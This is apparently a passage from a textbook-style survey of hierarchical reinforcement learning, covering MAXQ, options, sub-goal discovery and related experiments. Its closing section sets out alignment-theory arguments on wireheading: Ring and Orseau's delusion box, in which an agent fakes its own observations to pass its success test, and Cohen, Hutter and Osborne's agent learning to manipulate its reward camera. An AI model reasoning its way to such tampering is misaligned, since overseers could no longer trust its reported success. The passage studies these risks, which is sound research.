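The split lets each sub-task ignore facts that don't affect it. The way to a given square is the same whether or not the passenger is in the taxi, so "get" and "put" can share what "navigate" has learned. If every sub-task instead tracks the full state, MAXQ has to store 14,000 numbers for the taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for ordinary learning without a hierarchy.

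Dietterich compared the methods on a harder version of the task, in which moves sometimes went sideways and passengers sometimes changed their destination. When each sub-task used only the information relevant to it, MAXQ learned the best policy the hierarchy allowed in about 40,000 steps. Learning without a hierarchy took roughly twice as long to do as well. When every sub-task used all the information, MAXQ did better at first than learning without a hierarchy but took longer to converge, so most of the speedup came from leaving out irrelevant information.

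Leaving information out of a sub-task can also make credit harder to assign. Suppose the taxi can run out of fuel, with a penalty of 20. This will usually happen during "navigate", but if "navigate" ignores the fuel gauge, it cannot consistently predict the penalty. The mistake was the higher level's decision not to refuel. Dietterich called this the *hierarchical credit assignment problem*. His solution was for the designer to divide the reward by hand, assigning the fuel penalty to the top level. He left an automatic method to future research.

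### Pseudo-reward

A sub-task can often end in several states, some more useful than others. In MAXQ, the designer expresses these differences with a *pseudo-reward*, a number that is given when the sub-task ends and depends on its final state. Dietterich normally used 0 for goal states and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all other final states.

The pseudo-reward has to stay inside the sub-task. If the higher levels' values included it, those levels would optimise the designer's hints along with the real task reward. MAXQ therefore learns two completion values for each choice: one with the pseudo-reward, which the sub-task uses to choose its actions, and one without it, which the higher levels use.

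This protects the accounts but not the tests themselves, and Dietterich found it was easy to make mistakes in writing them. For example, a robot might have to leave one room and reach a goal in the next. The first sub-task ends when the robot leaves the left-hand room. The second ends when it either reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room, but only reaching the goal should count as success. If both endings count, the robot will head for whichever is nearest, which from most positions is a door. It may then go back into the left-hand room, where the first sub-task sends it out again, and repeat this loop forever while both sub-tasks pass their tests.

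### Two rooms and two doors

Even when the tests are sound, a system can solve every sub-task perfectly and still do poorly overall. Dietterich showed this with a maze of two rooms joined by two doors. A warehouse version of the maze, with one detail added, shows two separate losses.

The delivery robot is at the gate in the left-hand room, and shelf 14 is in the right-hand room. The reward is −1 per move, with no discounting. The north doorway is 5 moves from the gate and 2 from the shelf. The south doorway is 3 moves from the gate and 6 from the shelf. The designer has supplied two sub-tasks, "leave the room" and "deliver". "Leave the room" counts as complete only when the robot is on the floor marker just beyond one of the doorways. Each marker is one move off the direct route, so visiting it adds two moves.

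| Route | Moves | What it is the best of |
|---|---|---|
| North doorway, then straight to the shelf | 5 + 2 = 7 | All policies |
| North doorway, by way of the marker | 5 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 9 | Policies that fit the hierarchy |
| South doorway, by way of the marker | 3 + 1 + 1 + 6 = 11 | Each sub-task on its own terms |

Dietterich calls the 9-move policy *hierarchically optimal*. It is two moves longer than the best policy because "leave the room" has to end on a marker. The 11-move policy is *recursively optimal*, which means that each sub-task's policy is the best possible given the policies of the sub-tasks below it. "Leave the room" has a pseudo-reward of 0 at both markers, so it goes to the nearer one, the south marker, which is 4 moves away rather than 6. "Deliver" then takes the shortest route from there. MAXQ converges to the recursively optimal policy, so more training would not remove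 the extra moves.

Better pseudo-rewards would send the robot through the north door. The shelf is 3 moves from the north marker and 7 from the south one. If the designer sets the pseudo-rewards to −3 and −7, "leave the room" totals −9 by the north door and −11 by the south. But these are the true values of the two markers, which the designer would normally not know. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed in 1995 to start from guesses, solve the problem, correct the guesses and repeat. Their method reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly can take as long as solving it once without a hierarchy.

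A designer can also avoid the problem by replacing "leave the room" with one sub-task for each door. Each sub-task then has a single end state, and the higher level learns from the task reward which door is better. However, the system has more sub-tasks to learn. Dietterich thought that earlier researchers had missed the problem because their sub-tasks all had single end states.

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes the two approaches as differing in exit reward, the reward a sub-task gets when it stops. A feudal worker's exit reward is zero, so its learning doesn't depend on the higher level's values. An option's exit reward can be the higher level's value of the state where the option stops, which rewards it for choosing the north door.

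Dietterich chose recursive optimality despite the loss because it lets a system learn each sub-task without knowing what it will be used for. A "leave the room" policy that takes the nearest door works for any shelf, but pseudo-rewards of −3 and −7 are right only for shelf 14.

### Interrupting an option

The robot could save the two moves to and from the marker by switching options in the doorway, which is called *interruption*. At every step, the higher level compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of the best option it could start now, and switches if the second is higher.

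Suppose "deliver" can start in either doorway. At the north doorway, continuing to the marker and then delivering takes 4 more moves, while starting "deliver" at once takes 2. The same switch saves two moves at the south doorway:

| Door that "leave the room" has learned to use | Moves if it runs to the end | Moves if the higher level can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| South | 11 | 9 |
| North | 9 | 7 |

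The success test comes late, since it still fails when the robot is in the doorway and has already left the room. Interruption makes up for this delay but doesn't correct the choice of door. While the robot is in the left-hand room, "leave the room" is the only sub-task it can run, so the higher level can't switch to a better one.

Leslie Kaelbling used a similar idea in 1993 for finding routes across a grid with a set of landmarks. Her system estimated distances as if the agent had to pass through the landmarks. But at each step the agent moved towards whichever landmark was best from its current square, so it could turn off before reaching one. Dietterich extended this to hierarchies with any number of levels, and proved that if the stored values are correct, choosing afresh at every step is never worse than following the original hierarchical policy. In the taxi experiment, the ordinary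 hierarchical policy was slow to respond when a passenger changed destination. MAXQ reached the best possible performance when it could interrupt a subtask and choose again.

The condition about correct values matters in practice because a higher level that can interrupt sub-tasks needs good values in every state, not only in those where a sub-task can start or end. A taxi that has always run its sub-tasks to the end has hardly any experience of choosing "put down" away from the four marked squares. Dietterich warned that switching such a taxi to interruption after training gives quite bad results. He phased interruption in instead, first letting sub-tasks run for up to 500 actions and then lowering the limit by 10 after each trial until it reached 1.

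### Training for interruption

Liu and Jing separate two questions that Dietterich's schedule handles together. One is whether the higher level can interrupt when the system is in use. The other is whether it learned its choices assuming that it could interrupt. They argue that Sutton, Precup and Singh identified the loss from being unable to interrupt during use, but overlooked the loss from learning without that assumption.

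Their example is a small grid with a large obstacle in the middle and a corridor on either side. The higher level can only pick sub-goals exactly five moves away. Certain squares have a 50 per cent chance of carrying the agent further along, which sometimes makes the current sub-goal pointless. The table gives the expected number of moves to the goal:

| How the higher level was trained | Sub-goals run to the end | New choice at every step |
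|---|---|---|
| To run sub-goals to the end | 12 | 11 |
| To choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

The policy that produced the first row takes the left-hand corridor. Half the time, a lucky square carries the agent one square past its sub-goal. If the agent has to finish the sub-goal, it moves back one square and then forward again. Interruption saves those two moves, an average saving of one move.

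Under the second row's policy, the agent goes to a square on the right that may carry it almost all the way to the goal. If nothing happens, it steps off and on again until the square carries it. This works well only if the agent can then drop its sub-goal. Otherwise, after landing five moves from the goal, it goes back four squares to finish its sub-goal. The same policy is therefore the best in one column and the worst in the other.

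Liu and Jing prove that this order holds for every two-level hierarchy, although some of the four results may be equal. The proof compares the best higher-level policies of each kind and keeps the lower-level skills fixed. In deeper hierarchies, the advantage of interruption holds only under a further condition, for example that the top level can directly choose anything the levels below it can. Otherwise, interruption can worsen the result, because the middle levels may be optimizing their own rewards.

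Their experiments mostly support this. One used a grid of four rooms where moves sometimes slipped in a random direction. With eight learned options and a one in three chance of a slip, the agent took 28.9 steps on average when it ran options to the end, 23.4 when it could interrupt the same policies, and 16.8 with policies trained for interruption. For a simulated walking robot, allowing interruption after training raised the success rate from 49 to 72 per cent in a task with random disturbances, but only from 92 to 94 per cent in the ordinary version. On a simulated running task, the gains were 0.5 per cent with two options and 7 per cent with eight, both small compared with the variation between runs. Interruption seems to help most when chance events often make a sub-goal out of date.

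Liu and Jing tried interrupting options from the start of training in the four rooms, and it worked less well than the other methods. If the higher level keeps interrupting an option, the option rarely reaches its stopping point and has little chance to learn how to get there. The method that did best in most of the four-room settings ran options to the end while collecting experience, but updated the higher level's values as if that level could choose again at every step.

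### Planning over an expert's map

Designers still supply sub-goals because a good hierarchy saves a great deal of exploration, but a bad one can do harm. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, gives the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill spares a robot from learning the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A robot restricted to that skill then can't open a door that it could have opened by choosing its own movements.

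A recent method keeps the expert's sub-goals but removes the obligation to follow them. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, ask an expert for a simplified model of the task, such as a map of grid squares or of rooms and doors. At each step:

1. The system finds the agent's current place on the map.
2. It plans the shortest route to the goal and takes the next place on the route as the sub-goal.
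3. The agent's policy, which receives the sub-goal as an input, picks a movement.
4. The agent receives the task reward and a potential-based bonus, with the map's estimate of the remaining distance as the (negative) potential.

This is close to the opposite of the feudal rule. The agent earns no reward for obedience itself, and if it leaves the planned route, the system plans again from where it is. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that the sub-goals leave the best policy unchanged, because a sub-goal depends only on the current state and the task, and the policy may respond to it with any movement. The agent could therefore eventually overcome even a very inaccurate map, if the learning algorithm finds the best policy. As with shaping in general, the proof puts no limit on how long this takes.

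They tested the method on simulated tasks such as fetching a key to open a door. Agents trained on mazes with at most one internal wall solved more than 90 per cent of mazes with two or three, using the grid map and no further training. Shaping without sub-goals did as well in a simple U-shaped maze but struggled when the layout changed from one attempt to the next. The map also had to be detailed enough. In single-room mazes, the map of rooms gave the agents almost no intermediate feedback, and they did poorly.

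In a naive version of the grid map, a locked door took up a whole square, and the map didn't record which side of the door the agent was on. The planner could therefore set a sub-goal that was impossible to reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian corrected this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring square. A smaller mismatch remained, since an agent could slip through a partly open door before the map showed it as open.

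## How systems find their own sub-goals, and whether this helps, 2001 to 2026

Designers can choose bad sub-goals, and some environments are too unfamiliar for anyone to choose good ones. Since about 2001, researchers have looked for ways for a system to find sub-goals from its own experience. Their methods use different criteria for a good sub-goal.

Most of these ideas can be shown on one small map. Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor of four rooms, arranged two by two. Each room has 5 × 5 squares, and a one-square doorway in the middle of each inner wall joins neighbouring rooms, making 104 squares in all. The robot moves one square at a time. It starts in the north-west room and has to reach a shelf in the south-east room, going through either the north and east doorways or the west and south ones.

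### Comparing successes with failures

Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed in 2001 that a good sub-goal is a state that successful attempts pass through and failed attempts don't. They called their measure *diverse density*. In the simple version that Klissarov and colleagues give, a state's score depends on the share of each attempt that the system spent there. If the shares are $p_1, p_2, \dots$ for the successful attempts and $f_1, f_2, \dots$ for the failed ones, the score is

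$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots) \times (1 - f_1) \times (1 - f_2) \times \dots$$

Suppose the robot has succeeded twice, in 20 steps each time, by the north and east doorways. It has also failed twice, spending 50 steps in the first room each time.

| Square | Visits in the two successes | Visits in the two failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North doorway | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.0025 |
| A square in the first room | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 0.0020 |
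| A square in the last room, off one of the routes | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The system turns states with high scores into sub-goals and trains an option to reach each one. The scores are crude because there are so few attempts. The shelf itself scores 0.0025, and one successful attempt through the west and south doorways would reduce the north doorway's score to 0.

The bigger limitation is that the robot has to succeed before it can find any sub-goals, so the method can't help with the first success. The method also relies on the success test to separate successful attempts from failed ones. If the test accepts a trolley in the north-east room, the robot will find sub-goals on the way to the trolley.

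### Narrow passages

Other methods choose sub-goals based on how states connect instead of on outcomes. They represent each state as a point in a graph and connect two points if a single action leads from one to the other. In these methods, a good sub-goal is a *bottleneck*, a narrow passage between large regions of the graph.

One way to find a bottleneck is to look for the minimum cut, the smallest set of connections whose removal separates the start from the goal. Ishai Menache and colleagues used this method in their 2002 Q-Cut algorithm. If the robot starts in the centre of its room and the shelf is in the centre of the opposite one, the minimum cut severs two connections, one at a doorway on each route. A line straight across an open room would sever five. But a corner square has only two connections, so if the robot starts in a corner, cutting off that square also severs only two.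 Practical versions therefore favour cuts that leave a large region on each side.

Özgür Şimşek and Barto instead used *betweenness* in 2008, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}.$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The weight $w_{st}$ can reflect the reward for making the trip, but in this example it is 1 for every pair. Counting each pair of squares once, the north doorway's score comes from three sources:

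- The two northern rooms have 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of squares between them, and every shortest path between those rooms uses the north doorway.
- Diagonally opposite rooms have another 1,250 pairs. Each pair of rooms has two routes, and by symmetry the north doorway gets half of the total, which is 625.
- Pairs that include another doorway add 50.5.

The total is about 1,300, or a quarter of all the pairs that the doorway could lie between. An outer corner of a room scores 2.7. Nearly all the same paths cross the squares on either side of the doorway, and these squares score slightly more than the doorway itself. A program therefore has to choose one square from each cluster of high scores.

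A bottleneck depends on the layout, not the reward, so the same four doorways are useful wherever the shelf is. Reaching one also makes exploration easier, because a robot standing in a doorway can enter the next room with a single random move. However, these methods need a graph of the states, which soon becomes too large to build. Şimşek's earlier L-Cut algorithm reduced this problem by using only the states from one attempt at a time.

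### Directions across the map

*Spectral* methods use the same graph but look for directions in which the robot can travel a long way. They start from a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian,

$$\mathcal{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - A)D^{-1/2}.$$

$A$ records which states are neighbours and $D$ records how many neighbours each state has. An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state, and a small eigenvalue means that the numbers change little between neighbours. If each room counts as a single state with two neighbours, the eigenvectors are:

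| Eigenvalue | North-west | North-east | South-east | South-west | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | West from east |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | North from south |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | One diagonal pair from the other |

In 2017, Marlos Machado and colleagues turned each eigenvector into an *eigenoption*. The option receives a pseudo-reward equal to the change in the state's number, so the second row yields one option for going west and, with the signs reversed, one for going east. The option stops when no further move can raise the total. This pseudo-reward has the same form as an undiscounted potential-based bonus, with the eigenvector as the potential, so the robot gets no net pseudo-reward for walking in circles.

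The approach doesn't need a complete map. *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards* (Machado and Bowling, 2016) describes an earlier version, in which an agent acts at random and records how its observations change at each step. A standard matrix method then groups changes that happen together. If an agent wanders out of a building, for example, the light, temperature and ground all change at once, and the method combines these changes into a single purpose, "outside the building". The agent learns to achieve each purpose, adds the resulting options to its possible actions, and repeats the process.

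They tested this on a ring of 4,096 positions with no rewards, giving the agent 1,000 steps to collect data in each round. The options grew longer each round and took the agent further from its starting point. A single decision could now produce an event that had previously required a lucky series of moves, and this brought other rare events within reach.

Neural networks can estimate the eigenvectors when there are too many states to list, and researchers have used them to do this in Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. The basic method ignores the task reward, though, so a robot may learn to visit remote corners that are irrelevant to its task. In 2025 Tse and colleagues included reward in the matrix, which changed how agents using the options explored around areas with penalties.

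### Working backwards from the goal

A list of reachable places is not yet a plan, because an option may end somewhere that no other option can start from. George Konidaris and Barto addressed this in 2009 with *skill chaining*, which builds options backwards from the goal:

1. The system learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby.
2. It records the states where this option succeeded or failed, and trains a classifier to predict where it will succeed.
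3. The region where success is likely becomes the sub-goal of a new option.
4. The system repeats these steps until the region for some option includes the start.

For the robot, the first option might work from anywhere in the south-east room. The second would then aim for that room, and the third for the region where the second works. This meets the requirement in LaValle's textbook that each command end in a situation from which the next will work.

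The classifier's predictions are uncertain, and the errors add up. If each of four options succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds only about 66 per cent of the time. The options also keep changing as the system learns, so old successes and failures become out of date. A later version by Akhil Bagaria and colleagues tracks the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses optimistic estimates when deciding whether to try an option, which produces more data, but cautious ones when choosing a region as the target of another option.

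Like diverse density, skill chaining cannot begin without at least one known way to reach the goal. Klissarov and colleagues therefore describe its options as good for exploiting a known solution, but say that finding that solution requires a separate exploration method or human demonstrations.

### Skills with recognisable results

A system can also learn skills without any goal by trying to make their results different from each other. A well-known method is *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2019. The system picks a skill number $z$ at random and follows that skill's policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out from each visited state which skill was running. The skill then earns

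$$r^z(s) = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that skill in the first place.

With four equally likely skills, the robot earns log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0 in a state that gives the discriminator no information about the skill, and log 4, or about 1.39, in a state that identifies the skill with certainty. The robot could earn this higher reward by visiting a different room with each skill, which would be useful, but it would earn just as much by visiting a different square of the same room with each skill.

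In practice, skills of this kind tend to stay within a small area. The discriminator makes this worse because its predictions are uncertain in unfamiliar states, so the reward for reaching them is low. Later methods add a bonus for novelty or reward skills for making large changes. *Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills*, by Archit Sharma and colleagues, also rewards predictable results, since a planner can't make much use of a skill whose outcome it can't predict.

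### Options that collapse

*Option-critic*, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017, has no separate objective for each option. It learns the options' policies, their stopping conditions and the higher level's choices together from the task reward. To learn when option $o$ should stop in state $s$, it uses the difference

$$A(s,o) = q(s,o) - v(s),$$

where $q(s,o)$ is the value of continuing with the option and $v(s)$ is the value of choosing again. Training makes stopping more likely where this difference is negative and less likely where it is positive.

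The options often become useless during training. They may shrink until each lasts a single step, leaving the higher level to choose every action, or one option may run for the whole attempt. Bacon and colleagues attributed this to single actions being enough to solve any such task. The formula leads to the same conclusion. If the higher level always chooses the best option, $v(s)$ is the highest of the options' values, so $A$ is never above zero. Choosing again is then always at least as good as continuing, and the task reward gives no extra credit for a long option.

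The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a fixed amount added to $A$. Suppose continuing is worth 0.60 and choosing again is worth 0.61. $A$ is then −0.01, and training pushes the option to stop. Adding 0.05 gives +0.04, so training pushes the option to continue. The designer no longer chooses the sub-goals but still has to set this amount for each environment, which influences how long the sub-goals last. Setting it too high would encourage one option to run forever.

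In a four-room grid, the options learned by option-critic helped the system adapt when the goal moved, and in some experiments the learned stopping points were at bottlenecks. But option-critic needs an informative task reward, so it is a poor fit for a robot that has never reached the shelf.

### The best set of options is hard to compute

These methods all rely on a stand-in for usefulness, such as narrowness or diversity. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) asked in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* how hard it is to find the options that are actually best for planning. Their planner uses *value iteration*, which repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. Each pass moves a reward back by one step or, as in learning, by the whole length of an option. The task is to find the smallest set of options that lets the planner finish within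 a given number of passes.

They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof shows that a fast solution would also solve *set cover*, the hard problem of choosing the fewest groups that together include every item. Suppose the items are 1 to 5 and the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. The proof builds a map where each item leads to the groups that contain it, each group leads to its own waiting room, and each waiting room leads to the goal. An item is therefore three steps from the goal. If the planner has only two passes, each item needs an option that runs straight from one of its groups to the goal. The smallest set of options therefore corresponds to the smallest set of groups that covers all the items, which in this example is both groups.

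Even a nearly best set of options is hard to find. For tasks where actions always have the same result, Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm whose set is larger than the best one by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the problem's size. They show that no efficient algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. When actions have random results, the guarantee is hardly better than for adding every candidate option. Their algorithms also take longer than solving the original task, so they are useful for judging other methods but not for planning.

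The result is about the worst case. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes it to suggest that no algorithm can efficiently find the right options for all problems, though finding them may be easier for a well-chosen subset of problems. The proof also concerns planning with a known map, and options that speed up planning don't necessarily speed up learning. Still, the result explains why researchers rely on rules of thumb. If any option were allowed, the best one for a single task would be the complete solution, which the planner doesn't have.

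### How people divide tasks

Sub-goals are more useful when a system faces many tasks in the same place. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defined the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest to find solutions across a set of tasks. In the paper's grid of rooms, an agent with ready-made options for reaching the doorways learned the shortest path much faster than an agent with no options. An agent whose options led to corners learned much more slowly than the one with none.

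One reason is that every option adds another choice. In a square with four possible moves, a robot choosing at random picks the right move one time in four. If it also has four useless options, the chance falls to one in eight. A useful option makes up for this by replacing a long run of correct choices with a single choice.

Solway and colleagues measured this balance as the length of the shortest code for all the solutions. "North doorway, east doorway, shelf" is shorter than a list of twelve moves, but naming the doorways shortens the whole code only if they appear in enough solutions. They proved that the hierarchy with the shortest code also needs the fewest trial-and-error attempts, on a suitable average. Across the four hierarchies they compared on the grid of rooms, that average ranged from 685 attempts, for the division at the doorways, to 65,947. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle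 in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the best division has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk.

They then ran four experiments with students, who learned small maps and planned routes or solved puzzles on them. The results suggested that people divide tasks where the theory predicts. In one, ten students worked with a map of two clusters that met at a single location. When they picked out locations on a route, they tended to choose the meeting point first. In an earlier study by Anna Schapiro and colleagues, people watched a sequence of images that followed a random path through a hidden graph, and they marked the moves between clusters as natural breaks.

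This supports bottlenecks as sub-goals, at least on small maps where every journey is equally likely. But it doesn't explain how a learner could find them early enough to use them. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* points out that the account of Solway and colleagues takes the best paths as given and then encodes them. A newcomer to a building doesn't know the best paths yet. The paper instead proposes that people break up tasks by weighing the quality of a solution against the effort of planning it.

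### The cost of discovery

Finding a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one. Klissarov and colleagues call this a common pitfall. Suppose finding the doorways takes the robot 100,000 steps and knowing them saves 5,000 steps on each new delivery task. The robot needs 20 tasks to make up the steps it used, so if it has only one shelf to learn, it should start on the deliveries directly. Existing data or a pretrained model can reduce the experience and computation needed, because the system then doesn't have to find all of the structure itself.

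Finding a hierarchy takes effort, and a badly matched one can also slow learning and make exploration worse than random movement, as the corner options did. A system that can act only through its options may also miss the best solution, as with the stuck door. A hierarchy should therefore be judged by its results on the tasks the system will face. Researchers have often reported good results without establishing which part of the hierarchy produced them.

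### Why hierarchy helped simulated robots

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the possible reasons why hierarchy helps. They used a simulated four-legged robot in four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside, pushing a small block to a target, and doing the same in a maze. Each method got 10 million steps and five runs. Hierarchical methods could do well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

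In the main hierarchical method, a higher level chose a target position every ten steps and a lower level learned to move the robot's legs towards it. Nachum and colleagues first varied this interval separately for learning and for gathering experience. For learning, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. For gathering experience, holding each target longer helped in three of the four tasks, but even a robot that changed its target at every step made some progress.

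They next trained a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy, taking 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent and the rest from its own experience. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent in three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided that its updates added up rewards over three steps instead of one. Multi-step rewards alone hadn't been enough, so the shadow agent's improvement came from the better experience.

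Finally, they gave ordinary agents simpler ways to explore. One method, Explore & Exploit, switched between an agent that pursued the task reward and another that walked to randomly chosen positions. The other, Switching Ensemble, trained five agents on the task and regularly changed which was in control. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchical method in all four tasks except the block maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it in all except the obstacle task.

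| Proposed benefit of hierarchy | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Credit moves back several steps at a time | It helps, but an ordinary agent gets the same benefit from multi-step rewards |
| Positions are easier to learn about than joint movements | No noticeable benefit |
| Sticking to one behaviour for several steps explores further | It helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Exploring by position works better than exploring by joint movement | It helps, with or without a hierarchy |

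A robot in a corridor illustrates the third benefit. If it picks left or right at random before each of 100 steps, it typically ends about 10 steps from where it began. If it keeps to each random choice for 10 steps, it typically ends about 32 steps away after the same 100 steps.

The study is good evidence that these tasks didn't require a clever choice of sub-goals, since random targets did nearly as well. It is weaker evidence against sub-goals in general, because the researchers had specified that targets would be positions on the floor, which already removes much of the difficulty. They also tested only a few designs and didn't measure whether skills carried over to new tasks, where Solway and colleagues would expect the greatest benefit. Still, Nicholas Jong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2008 on simpler grid tasks. They found that options mainly helped exploration,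 and only when someone had designed them with a lot of knowledge of the task.

Later evidence on whether sub-goals help is mixed. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need* (2024), Grace Liu, Michael Tang and Benjamin Eysenbach gave a simulated robot arm one picture of the finished task, with no sub-goals or rewards for progress. It learned to move its hand, then push a block, then pick it up, all before its first success. They said they didn't fully understand why this worked. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Seohong Park and colleagues found that many methods that learn from recorded data stop improving on long tasks, even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount. Shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which a system must plan or pass back credit, helped considerably. Hierarchies and multi-step rewards are two ways to do this.

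### Necessary steps that earn nothing

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) showed in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* that the rarity of rewards can be a misleading measure of how hard a task is. They built a small grid with 101 possible transitions, three of which led to the goal and earned a reward. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions, one at a time. This raised the proportion of rewarded transitions from 3 in 101 to 3 in 97, but a robot exploring at random reached the goal less often because the disabled transitions had been part of useful routes.

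They argue that it matters more whether the necessary steps bring any reward. They define a bottleneck as the smallest set of transitions that every route from start to goal must cross, and say it has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of those transitions brings a reward. On the four-room floor, the robot has to pass through doorways to reach the shelf but gets no reward for doing so.

Their main test was a grid game for four cooperating agents. Laser beams block the way to the exit, and an agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass. The reward is 1 for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and −1 for dying in a beam, but crossing a beam safely earns nothing. They trained five methods for 4 million steps, with 16 runs of each. Two of the methods, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to find and use sub-goals, but neither did better than an ordinary method. When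 they added a potential-based bonus for crossing the beams, all five methods learned to complete the task.

In a smaller version with two beams, Molinghen and Lenaerts also delayed the bonus by up to four steps after a crossing. The agents received the same number of rewards in every case, but they learned better the sooner the bonus came.

The older discovery methods have trouble here too. Diverse density compares successful attempts with failures, and the agents had no successes. A graph-based method found the bottleneck on a simple map with one agent, gave a less certain result with two, and missed it with three. Each extra agent multiplies the number of states. One robot on the four-room floor has 104 possible positions, while four robots have about 110 million combinations, so the system rarely revisits a state and can't build a useful graph.

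Molinghen and Lenaerts conclude that no existing method overcomes the problem. This claim is broader than their experiments, which covered one game and left out eigenoptions and diversity methods, neither of which needs a task reward. Such methods might lead the agents across the beams by accident, but nothing in them would favor a crossing over any other change in the agents' positions. The bonus worked because the researchers already knew which steps were necessary.

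## Why a system might satisfy the test instead of the goal: arguments from alignment theory, 2011 to 2026

In the examples so far, a robot finds the weakness in its success test by accident. It leaves a parcel on the trolley once, gets the reward and does it again. Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also considers agents that could figure out how their success test works and look for ways to pass it without achieving the goal. Most of its arguments concern agents more capable than any that existed when the arguments were made, so the conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about how such an agent would learn and plan.

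### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program this *delusion box* to replace any observation with another, so the delivery robot could show itself a picture of the parcel on shelf 14. Their argument goes like this:

1. The agent picks the actions that it expects to bring the most utility, a number calculated from its observations.
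2. The agent can set those observations directly.
3. Setting them brings as much utility as changing the world would, and is usually quicker or more reliable.
4. The agent will therefore use the box.

Ring and Orseau also worked out how confident the agent must be that it has such a box. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the agent expects an average of $\bar r$ if it leaves the box alone, and it gives the box a probability $P$ of existing. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone earns at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since a world without a box might pay full reward. Using the box is therefore better once

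$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work needs to be at most 67 per cent sure, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be at most 91 per cent sure.

The threshold can be far lower for an agent that gets utility only once, when it reaches a goal. In the paper's version, the utility halves with each step of delay. If an honest delivery takes 20 steps and a single faked image passes the test, the agent will use the box even if it thinks the chance of having one is only 1 in 524,288.

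An agent that tries to predict its observations also uses the box, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box off, since it learns nothing about the world from faked images. Ring and Orseau then considered agents whose code the environment can overwrite. In a simple case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it gets full reward as long as it keeps running with the box on.

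These agents are idealised and too demanding for any computer to run. Ring and Orseau offered "statements" and "arguments" where they had no proofs. In his reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard rejects the first premise and proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world. A robot designed this way would predict that the box changes the picture but leaves the parcel at the gate, so it would have no reason to use the box.

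Defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world requires that model to be accurate. Hibbard answers that an agent without an accurate model has more basic problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But someone also has to write a function that finds "parcel on shelf 14" in the model, which is hard if the agent learned the model itself.

### What past rewards can't settle

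Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument in 2022 about agents that must learn where their reward comes from. In their example, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number that reaches the camera.

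As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards, so more experience of this kind can't distinguish them. The agent can test them by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera, which would gain nothing under the first hypothesis but give a reward of 1 under the second. If the agent gets the 1, it has learned that controlling the camera brings more reward than improving the world.

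The designer can't remove this ambiguity by choosing rewards more carefully, because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical signal. For the delivery robot, the two hypotheses about what earns the reward are "the parcel is on the shelf" and "the image passes the test". Putting a parcel on the trolley tests which is correct.

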